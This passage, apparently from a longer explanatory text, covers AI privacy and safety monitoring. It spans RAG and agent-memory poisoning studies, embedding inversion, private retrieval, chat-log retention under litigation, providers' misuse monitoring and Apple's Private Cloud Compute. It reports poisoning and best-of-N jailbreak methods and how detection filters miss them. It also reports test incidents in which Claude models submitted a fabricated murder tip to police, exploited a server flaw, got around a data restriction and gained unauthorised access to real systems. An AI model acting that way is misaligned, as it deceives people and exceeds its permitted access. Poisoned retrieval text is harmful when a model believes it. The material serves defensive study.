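Security researchers call this poisoning. In a typical experiment, they choose some questions and a wrong answer to each, plant texts supporting those answers in a large document store, and count how often the model gives the wrong answers. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared an older attack, PoisonedRAG, with two versions of a new one called CorruptRAG. HotpotQA and MS-MARCO are standard sets of questions. The defence in these tests is correct knowledge expansion, which, as its name suggests, gives the model more correct material to set against the planted text.

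| Questions | Attack | Wrong answers, no defence | Wrong answers, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 83% | 1% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 97–98% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 69% | 17% |
| MS-MARCO | CorruptRAG | 92–96% | 72–77% |

The defence nearly eliminated the older attack on HotpotQA, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about three times in four. A different defence, which tries to detect malicious texts, caught none of the CorruptRAG texts on HotpotQA, though it caught 96% of the texts from a simple prompt-injection attack, which plants instructions for the model to follow. It also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean texts in the CorruptRAG tests, so a company that used it on its handbook would lose many good passages and keep the forged ones.

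Results for other filters look better, though mostly against older attacks. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) used properties that distinguish planted texts from clean ones to remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. They report performance close to that of an unattacked RAG system. But they designed the filters to stop PoisonedRAG, and the CorruptRAG results suggest that success against one attack is a poor guide to success against the next. A filter also needs a threshold of suspicion above which it discards a passage. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) criticises tests of these defences because a filter can rank poisoned texts as more suspicious than clean ones and still have no threshold that works in practice.

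### Experiments with poisoned memories

Poisoning an agent's saved memory can do more lasting harm, because the agent may read a malicious web page once, save a false note from it and act on the note weeks later. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with persistent memory. They completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly with clean memories, but with poisoned memories and no defence they gave the response the attacker wanted in 55% to 67% of cases. High scores on clean tasks therefore did not show that the agents were safe. False notes did more damage when they came from tool results or other agents' messages than when the user typed them. This is a problem for systems built on connections such as MCP, where much of what the agent reads comes from tools.

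Other attacks have achieved higher rates. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses one in which the attacker only sends ordinary requests to an agent. Its inventors claimed that they got false records into the memory more than 95% of the time, and that the records had the intended effect in over 70% of cases on most datasets. According to the paper, however, these tests largely took place in idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack through web pages that worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, so software that removes duplicates would stop it. The published percentages are therefore probably a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed against a commercial product, but they show that models tend to treat what is in their memory as true.

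Ordinary safety filters don't help much against false records, because they are trained to spot harmful text and a false record can look harmless (for example, a note that some data has moved to a different database). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. It also found that agents do better on long tasks when they save a lot and consult their notes often, but that the same settings give attackers more opportunities.

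People other than criminals also have a motive for these attacks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for them, cites a Microsoft security post from February 2026 about "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of AI memory for profit.

Where the memory is stored affects how far a false note spreads and who can remove it. A false note on a shared server can reach every user, but the operator can delete it once for everyone and may have a record of who wrote it. If the note is stored on one laptop, it misleads only that laptop's user, who has to find it without the provider's help.

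### What stored embeddings reveal

Short texts can often be recovered from their embeddings, even though an embedding is just a list of numbers. A company that stores its customers' embeddings with an outside firm may therefore be exposing the text itself. The intermediate values of a split model can also be turned back into text. Embeddings should be harder to reverse, because an embedding compresses a whole passage into one list of fixed size, while a split model sends a separate list for every token.

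The best-known reconstruction method, vec2text, introduced in 2023, guesses the text and then improves the guess by comparing its embedding with the real one, as *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) explains. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models and an older research model. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. Embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small revealed the most in every category. From these, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. Many of the remaining guesses must have been close, since all the prose categories scored above 87 out of 100 on a measure of similar meaning. Short pieces of code were harder to recover.

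A search query is about sixty to eighty characters long, so a phone gains little privacy by sending a question's embedding instead of its words. The results are weaker evidence about whole documents, although RAG systems split documents into passages.

An attacker can learn private information without recovering an exact copy of the text. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) tested a method on emails from the energy company Enron. The method recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every embedding model tested. Unlike Vec2text, it doesn't require training a separate reconstruction model for each embedding model.

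According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), these attacks assume the attacker has both the stored embeddings and the embedding model that produced them. Needing the model is weak protection when anyone can rent it. The paper also reviews defences. One adds random noise to the embeddings, which makes reconstruction harder but also distorts the similarities the search relies on. Another multiplies every embedding by a secret number, which is useless because an attacker can reverse it without knowing the number. If the number is 7, the passage on unused holiday becomes (4.2, 5.6, 0), and dividing by that vector's length, which is also 7, gives back (0.6, 0.8, 0).

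For now it is safest to protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* advises owners of sensitive data not to store embeddings in a database they don't fully trust.

### Fetching a record without revealing which one

A device normally has to tell a server which record it wants. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues showed how to avoid this in *Private Information Retrieval*, first presented in 1995. Their simplest scheme needs two servers with identical copies of the database. It combines records using exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing a record with the same string twice gives back the original record.

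Take a database of four records:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 |
| 2 | 1011 |
| 3 | 0001 |
| 4 | 1100 |

The user wants record 3.

1. The user's device tosses a coin for each record to pick a random set. Suppose it gets {1, 4}.
2. It sends this set to server A.
3. It sends server B the same set with record 3 switched, which means adding it if it is missing and removing it if it is there. Server B therefore receives {1, 3, 4}.
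4. Server A XORs the records in its set and replies with 0110 ⊕ 1100 = 1010.
5. Server B does the same and replies with 0110 ⊕ 0001 ⊕ 1100 = 1011.
6. The device XORs the two replies. Records 1 and 4 cancel out, leaving 1010 ⊕ 1011 = 0001, which is record 3.

Four records have 16 possible sets, and each server is equally likely to receive any of them whichever record the user wants, so neither server's operator can learn anything from its set about the user's choice, however much computing power it has. In the example, server A's set doesn't even include record 3.

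If the two operators compare sets, though, they can see that the sets differ only in record 3. Chor and colleagues assume operators won't do this because getting caught would ruin their business, as fraud would ruin a bank's. They advise anyone who finds that too risky not to use the scheme. The scheme also gives no protection if one company runs both servers, even if they are on different continents.

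The scheme transfers much less data than a full download when records are large. For a million records of 10 KB each, the device sends each server a million bits, or 125 KB, and each server replies with 10 KB. That makes 270 KB in total, against 10 GB for downloading the whole database. However, each server has to XOR about half the database, some 5 GB, to answer one query. It could skip unwanted records only if it had some information about the query. Chor and colleagues also describe two-server schemes that need much less communication, growing only with the cube root of the database's size in bits.

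They prove that with a single server, perfect privacy is possible only by downloading all the records. Roughly, if the query gives no clue to which record the user wants, the reply must contain enough information to work out any of them. Encryption can avoid this if the user accepts a weaker guarantee, in which the server could in theory work out which record the user wants, but only with an impossible amount of computing.

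### Apple's landmark search

Apple uses this kind of encryption in Enhanced Visual Search, which lets people find their photos by typing a landmark's name. The search works even for photos with no saved location, according to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*. The phone can't hold Apple's whole index of landmarks, and Apple wanted to avoid receiving people's photos.

The system relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to calculate with encrypted numbers. The result is also encrypted, and only the phone has the key. Cosine similarity consists mostly of multiplying and adding, which the encryption handles well. In *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem* (2024), Apple describes the process:

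1. A small model on the phone looks for a part of the photo that may show a landmark.
2. The phone computes an embedding of that part and rounds each number to 8 bits.
3. Apple's index consists of groups of similar landmarks, called shards. The phone has a list of their central points and picks the nearest.
4. The phone encrypts the embedding and sends it, with the shard's number, through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
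5. Apple's server computes the similarity between the encrypted embedding and the landmarks in the shard, then returns encrypted scores and landmark names.
6. The phone decrypts them, and another small model picks the best match, using the scores along with things like each landmark's popularity and location data on the phone.

Because the index is split into shards, Apple's server doesn't have to search all of it, but a query has to identify which shard to search, and that reveals something about the photo. Chor and colleagues had suggested the same compromise of revealing which portion of the database holds the record but not which record it is. Apple limits the leak with fake queries, which the server can't distinguish from real ones, and with the relay, which prevents the server from linking several queries to one phone.

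Apple gives the strength of this protection as ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ under differential privacy, a mathematical standard. Roughly, a change in a user's photo library can make anything the server observes at most e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely, apart from a failure probability of about one in a million. That limit is strict by the usual standards, but it still allows some information to leak, and it depends on Apple and the relay's operator not pooling what they know.

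The costs are now low enough for a free feature. *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues), which describes the design behind the feature, reports eight million queries in 117 minutes, or about 1,140 a second. It estimates that this is around 10,000 times as fast as the best earlier system, because earlier systems did at least one slow cryptographic operation per database entry for every query. Each phone needs to send fewer fake queries as more people use the service, so the method suits a company with Apple's customer base much better than a small one. Encrypted data is also bulky, so the phone rounds the embedding before encrypting it, and the server packs all the scores into a single encrypted reply.

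Apple uses a related method for exact matches. When parents restrict what a child's phone can open, the phone can check a web address against a list of adult sites on Apple's server without Apple learning the address. A provider can therefore maintain a safety filter centrally without seeing the addresses being checked.

Private search does not limit the power of whoever writes the database. If Apple gave a landmark the wrong name, phones would copy the error into people's photo libraries, and the encryption would make it harder for Apple to find out which libraries were affected. The feature also raised a question of consent because Apple switched it on by default, according to Jeremy Kun, who collected public reactions to it. Users can turn it off in the settings.

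Apple's server can process a landmark query without reading it, but a chatbot's server normally receives whole conversations in readable form. Unless protected hardware prevents the operator from reading these conversations, their privacy depends largely on how long the operator keeps them.

### Keeping and deleting conversations

A conversation can be stored in the user's chat history, in notes the assistant saved from it, in embeddings of its text, and in the provider's logs, which the provider may want to keep for detecting misuse. Deleting it from one place doesn't necessarily delete it from the others. The user also has to trust the provider to carry out the deletion, and in 2025 a US court temporarily stopped OpenAI from carrying out such deletions.

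The newspapers in the New York Times case wanted ChatGPT's logs because they might show the chatbot reproducing their articles. In January 2025 the court refused their request that OpenAI preserve all the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would do either without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user or a privacy law required deletion (Wang, 2025).

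OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court order to preserve them affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as most developers who used its models through the API, its interface for other programs. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or developers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI never stores those developers' prompts and answers, so it had nothing to preserve. A company would likewise have nothing to preserve if a conversation with an on-device model never left the phone. A court could still order the phone's owner to keep the conversation, but it would have to order each owner separately.

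District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that it was permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The chats most likely to be deleted might therefore be the most important evidence. Under the order, millions of people with no part in the dispute lost the ability to delete their conversations.

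The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the court approved in October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 web domains listed by the newspapers, many of them news sites. According to OpenAI, the data it kept dates from April to September 2025, and only a small legal and security team can access it.

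The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over logs as well as keep them. In November 2025 Wang told OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider in December, finding that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk given the removal of identities and a protective order. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of privacy but confirms that the company complied after losing its appeal to the district judge. It says the newspapers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York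 Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The two sides still disagree about deletion. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them. OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices in large lawsuits, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Rijo reported that, at the start of November, the court had not yet ruled on the main question of fair use.

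## What the provider can see of a model in use

Providers keep conversations so they can search them for fraud, hacking and propaganda, and for unwanted behavior by the model. It is hard to find a few harmful conversations among millions, and many customers don't want anyone to read their conversations.

### From a prompt to a ban

Monitoring a served model involves quick checks on each request and slower checks on stored data. A typical sequence looks like this:

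1. A classifier scores the prompt for signs of harmful use. If the score is high enough, the software refuses the request.
2. Another classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it short. With an agent, a classifier can also check each action before a program carries it out.
3. The provider stores the prompts, answers and scores for a set period.
4. Software compares the stored data from many requests, looking for patterns within one account or across several.
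5. Employees read some of the conversations that the software has flagged.
6. If they confirm misuse, the provider can restrict the account or ban it.

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had added a classifier to its own tests to check agents' actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier looks for models that try to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly get internet access. If it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

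A provider can check single prompts and answers without storing anything, but these checks miss misuse in which each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns show up only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument about people who coordinate across accounts and agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop.

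Human review mainly makes abuse detection more accurate. Microsoft lets some customers with confidential data opt out of storage and human review, but warns them that this may make detection less accurate.

### How long the records last

The table shows the usual retention periods in OpenAI's documentation for its API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* as it stood in February 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

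| Service | Data | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days |
| Anthropic's strongest models, for businesses | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days |
| Claude's consumer plans | Chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude's consumer plans | Chats flagged as violations | Up to 2 years |
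| Claude's consumer plans | Safety scores of flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

The last two rows mean that Anthropic can keep a user's bad score for five years after deleting the text needed to check it. If the user lets Anthropic train models on their chats, it may also keep those chats for up to five years, without the user's identity.

Business customers can often avoid storage through a zero data retention agreement, but the provider may still keep some data. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and approved customers take on responsibility for how their users behave. Even under the agreement, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse and keeps possible matches for staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material. Some features don't qualify for zero retention. For example, OpenAI keeps documents used in its hosted document search until the developer deletes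 them. A cache of encrypted keys and values from a prompt can also remain on the server's processors for up to 24 hours.

After notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI can also exclude it from zero retention on particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then store and read any of that customer's traffic that its classifiers flag.

Anthropic went further with the storage rule that Bedrock customers faced in June 2026. The rule applies on every platform to what Anthropic calls covered models, those with capabilities well beyond earlier generations. In November the covered models were three generations of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the newest being Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Google Cloud, like AWS, stores the data itself, for up to 30 days. Some business customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention while Anthropic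 introduces a replacement. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on their traffic and can withdraw the exemption if someone abuses it.

### What ChatGPT's logs revealed

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operators had set up the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America but mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

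The logs gave OpenAI evidence of who ran the center that the public could not get from its publications. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Because these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, OpenAI concluded that the Russian group probably controlled the center and was not merely observing it, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) explains. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI to save themselves work had helped get the operators caught.

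The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets. Both groups tried to hide their locations with VPNs, services that route traffic through other countries, but OpenAI still inferred where they were. Most of the Russian group's prompts were in Russian, and most of the Iranian group's were in Persian.

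The logs were less useful for measuring what the campaigns achieved. The Russian operators took credit in some of their reports for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to look for outside evidence, such as fact-checks, official denials and press coverage. On that basis it rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on its six-point scale of impact, on which few campaigns score above 2. The bans did not come early either. Antoniuk dates the first Iranian article OpenAI found to July 2025, about fifteen months before the announcement.

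Similar office paperwork has exposed other groups. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT edit work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection. But a provider has logs only of its own model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work. The published cases also probably overrepresent careless operators, because they include only those OpenAI caught.

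### A false tip that went unnoticed

A provider can have complete records and still fail to notice what is in them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

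Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

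The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to access data that required payment. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Anthropic ran both the model and the test, so customer privacy did not prevent it from finding the tip sooner. But the tip was hard for an automatic filter to spot. The instructions told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The message was short and polite. To flag it, a monitor would have had to work out that it was about a real murder but came from an invented witness.

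In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth case, from January.

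Anthropic made both discoveries well over 30 days after the events. If it had deleted its test logs on the schedule it uses for business customers, it would probably never have found the January break-in or the police tip. Retention periods therefore limit how late a provider can discover an incident. In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

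### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10 million conversations are misuse, and that a monitor catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

misuse flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

harmless conversations flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an employee needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 3,400 hours. Catching every case of misuse instead of 90% would add only 100 real alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 90,000 false ones.

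One remedy is a second monitor that checks only what the first one flagged. If it also keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, 810 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones remain. Reviewers could handle that many, but the two monitors together miss 190 of the 1,000 real cases. These figures also depend on the monitors making unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models with similar training.

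After discovering the January case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people some 300,000 hours at two minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four is a small sample, and a Claude model that reviews other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

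Looking at whole accounts can help even more. Suppose that every account in the first example has 20 conversations, so that 50 accounts are responsible for all the misuse and the other 499,950 are harmless. If the provider reviews only accounts with at least five flags, a harmless account has about a 1.4 in a million chance of being reviewed. Reviewers can then expect to see fewer than one harmless account and nearly all of the 50 responsible for misuse.

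Real use is messier than this calculation. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day would set off the same false alarm repeatedly, and a careful attacker would spread the work over many accounts. Still, the calculation supports the providers' argument that they need data from more than one request. Some of this data can be very limited, because counting flags per account doesn't require storing any text. Providers do need the text to check whether the flags were right, and to search later for misuse that no classifier was built to detect at the time.

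### The privacy objection

Critics of monitoring can point to the same arithmetic. In the first example, more than 99% of the conversations reviewers would open are harmless, and some will be about illness, debt or legal trouble. Thieves can steal stored text, and courts can demand it, as happened to OpenAI. Many businesses also face regulations or professional duties that restrict who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. This problem is more extreme for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for classified government work.

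Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains for covered models. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that monitoring also protects customers, since some misuse comes from people who have stolen a customer's login. That is a good reason to watch for unusual activity, but a weaker reason to let the provider's employees read the text.

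Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that required data storage. By August 2026, providers were competing on this issue. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's new system with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since announced a similar system, and both companies are trying to find patterns across requests without their staff reading the text.

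OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems check related requests together. When they find a problem, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. A customer who thinks the alert is mistaken can appeal by showing OpenAI the relevant text.

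Anthropic designed its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons and for signs of stolen logins. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

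These arrangements work well when the customer is honest but has a dishonest employee, a stolen password or a malfunctioning agent. They are weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the alert then goes to people who would like to ignore it. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives, but it would do so without having read the conversation, and with so many false alarms it would sometimes penalise a customer who had done nothing wrong. The privacy of either system also depends on the checking software, unless protected hardware hides the text from whoever runs that software.

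### Filters on the device

A filter on a phone can refuse a request just as a server's filter can, but the provider gets no alert. Each copy of such a filter, like Apple's safety models on the Mac, covers only one device, so nobody can compare what happens across thousands of devices unless those devices report back.

That makes a difference with best-of-N jailbreaking. Suppose each variation of a forbidden prompt has a 1% chance of getting past a filter. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is:

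1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On a server, the provider would see the first few dozen refusals as a clear warning and could suspend the account. The provider cannot see the same refusals on a phone. The phone's software could count them and lock the feature for a while, but a patient user could wait or try another phone. A user who runs an open-weight model on a computer can leave out any separate filter.

If the Russian operators had written their memos with a downloaded model, OpenAI would not have seen those either. It might have seen a few forged documents and audio scripts, but not the discussions of wages and staffing that linked them to a front organisation.

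How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Anthropic requires retention only for its strongest models, and a phone model that mainly summarises messages offers little help to a spy or a hacker. This argument gets weaker as larger models fit onto phones, as Krause's did. Because the provider doesn't see conversations with an on-device model, the user gets a kind of privacy that doesn't depend on anyone's retention policy. Telemetry that copied conversations to the provider would remove that privacy, so engineers have looked for ways to send less information.

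### Counting without reading

Providers can learn a good deal about how people use a model without employees reading conversations. Anthropic introduced a system for this, Clio, in December 2024:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software computes an embedding of each summary and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model writes a title and a description for each group.
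4. The system drops groups that contain too few people, and employees browse the rest.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used prompts with a similar structure. Anthropic later used the same method for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. Clio limits what employees read, but the full conversations must still be on Anthropic's servers. Newer systems from OpenAI and Anthropic go further by letting customers store the text themselves.

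For on-device models, the phone can do part of the counting. Google named this approach federated analytics in 2020. Each phone calculates a small result, such as how many times a filter refused a request, and the server receives only the total over many phones. The phones can hide their individual results with random numbers that cancel out. Suppose phones A, B and C have counted 2, 0 and 5 refusals. A and B agree on the number 40, A and C on 15, and B and C on 23. In each pair, the first phone adds the number and the second subtracts it:

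A sends 2 + 40 + 15 = 57

B sends 0 − 40 + 23 = −17

C sends 5 − 15 − 23 = −33

The server adds these up and gets 7, the correct total. Real systems use much larger random numbers and wrap the sums around at a fixed limit, so no single report reveals anything. They also need a way to continue when a phone disconnects halfway through.

Simple counts don't show a provider what people use a model for. In 2025 Google described a system that does, and applied it to Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. Phones whose owners agreed to take part encrypt their transcripts and send them to protected hardware on a server. A language model there sorts each transcript into a category, and the system adds random noise to the totals before releasing them to Google's engineers. Because the transcripts leave the phone, the user has to trust the protected hardware and the software running on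 it.

Noise is necessary even in a total, because someone who knows all but one of the results can subtract them and find the last. The simplest way to add it is older than mobile phones. Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Suppose that a phone maker wants to know on what share of phones the filter refused a request last month. Each phone reports the truth with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. If p is the true share, the expected share of phones that report "yes" is:

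3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

The phone maker can therefore recover the true share by subtracting 1/4 from the share of "yes" reports and doubling the result. If 40,000 of a million phones refused a request, it can expect 30,000 true "yes" reports and 240,000 false ones. Together these are 27% of all reports, and 2 × (0.27 − 0.25) gives the true share, 4%.

A single report reveals little, since eight out of nine "yes" reports are false. A phone that refused a request is three times as likely to report "yes" as one that didn't. In differential privacy, this corresponds to ε ≈ 1.1, which is somewhat weaker protection than the 0.8 of Apple's landmark search. The protection weakens further if a phone keeps answering the same question with fresh random choices, because the answers average out to the truth. A phone can avoid this by randomizing its answer once and repeating it.

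This makes the estimate less accurate. With a million phones, the typical random error is about 0.09 percentage points, which hardly matters for a share of 4%. With a thousand phones it is 2.8 points, and the estimate is nearly useless. Rare misuse is much harder to measure. For something that happened on one phone in 10,000, like the misuse in the first example, the error with a million phones would be almost nine times the true share. Reducing the error to a third of that share would take nearly 700 million phones, and the phone maker would still not know which phones were involved.

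## Servers that process data their operator cannot read

A provider doesn't normally receive the text that an on-device model processes. Apple, Google and Meta have each built servers meant to offer similar privacy for models too large to run on a phone. Apple's landmark search protects privacy by calculating with encrypted numbers, but *PCC*, a June 2024 review by the security company Trail of Bits, describes that method as too slow for large language models. Servers running those models therefore have to decrypt each request. The companies try to stop the readable text from leaving the server, and they let the phone check the server's software before sending anything.

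Two techniques let a server process data that its operator cannot read. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. In remote attestation, a distant machine's hardware provides signed evidence of which software the machine is running.

### One request to Apple's servers

Apple announced its system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens when a request is too demanding for the phone:

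1. The phone puts together the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. It adds a single-use credential, which proves that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
2. The phone contacts Apple through another company's relay, as in the landmark search. Apple's software suggests a small group of servers, called nodes, that are ready for work.
3. Each node supplies a public key for encrypting messages to it, and signed hashes of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the hash.
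4. The phone checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a public log of Apple's releases. It rejects any node whose software isn't listed.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the accepted nodes can decrypt it.
6. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The evidence has to cover the encryption key as well as the software. Otherwise, a server could present reassuring evidence about its software and then have the phone encrypt the request with somebody else's key (Mortensen, 2025, *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*).

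Mortensen compares the credential to an arcade coin. A customer buys coins at the counter, the machines accept any valid coin, and nothing on the coin identifies the buyer. Apple does this with RSA blind signatures. In a toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. Apple signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it.

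1. The phone picks a random token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It multiplies the token by the cube of the disguise: 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The phone identifies itself and sends Apple the 7. Apple raises it to the seventh power, which leaves 28, and returns that.
3. The phone divides by the disguise and gets the signature: 28 ÷ 2 = 14.
4. Later, without identifying itself, the phone presents the token 5 with the signature 14. Since 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, the signature is valid.

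Apple signed the number 7 but later receives the token 5 and its signature, 14. Any other usable token could also have been disguised as 7, so Apple can't tell which customer is spending this one. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The public log makes it hard for Apple to secretly give one user's request to a node with special software, because Apple can add entries but can't remove or alter one without detection. A log entry doesn't mean that anyone has found the software safe. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if relevant software updates come out first, so a phone may trust software that no outsider has examined yet. If Apple released a version that copied requests, phones would accept it and researchers might not find out for weeks, though they would have lasting proof of what Apple had done.

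### Five requirements

Apple designed the system around five requirements, each enforced by several mechanisms:

| Requirement | Meaning | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
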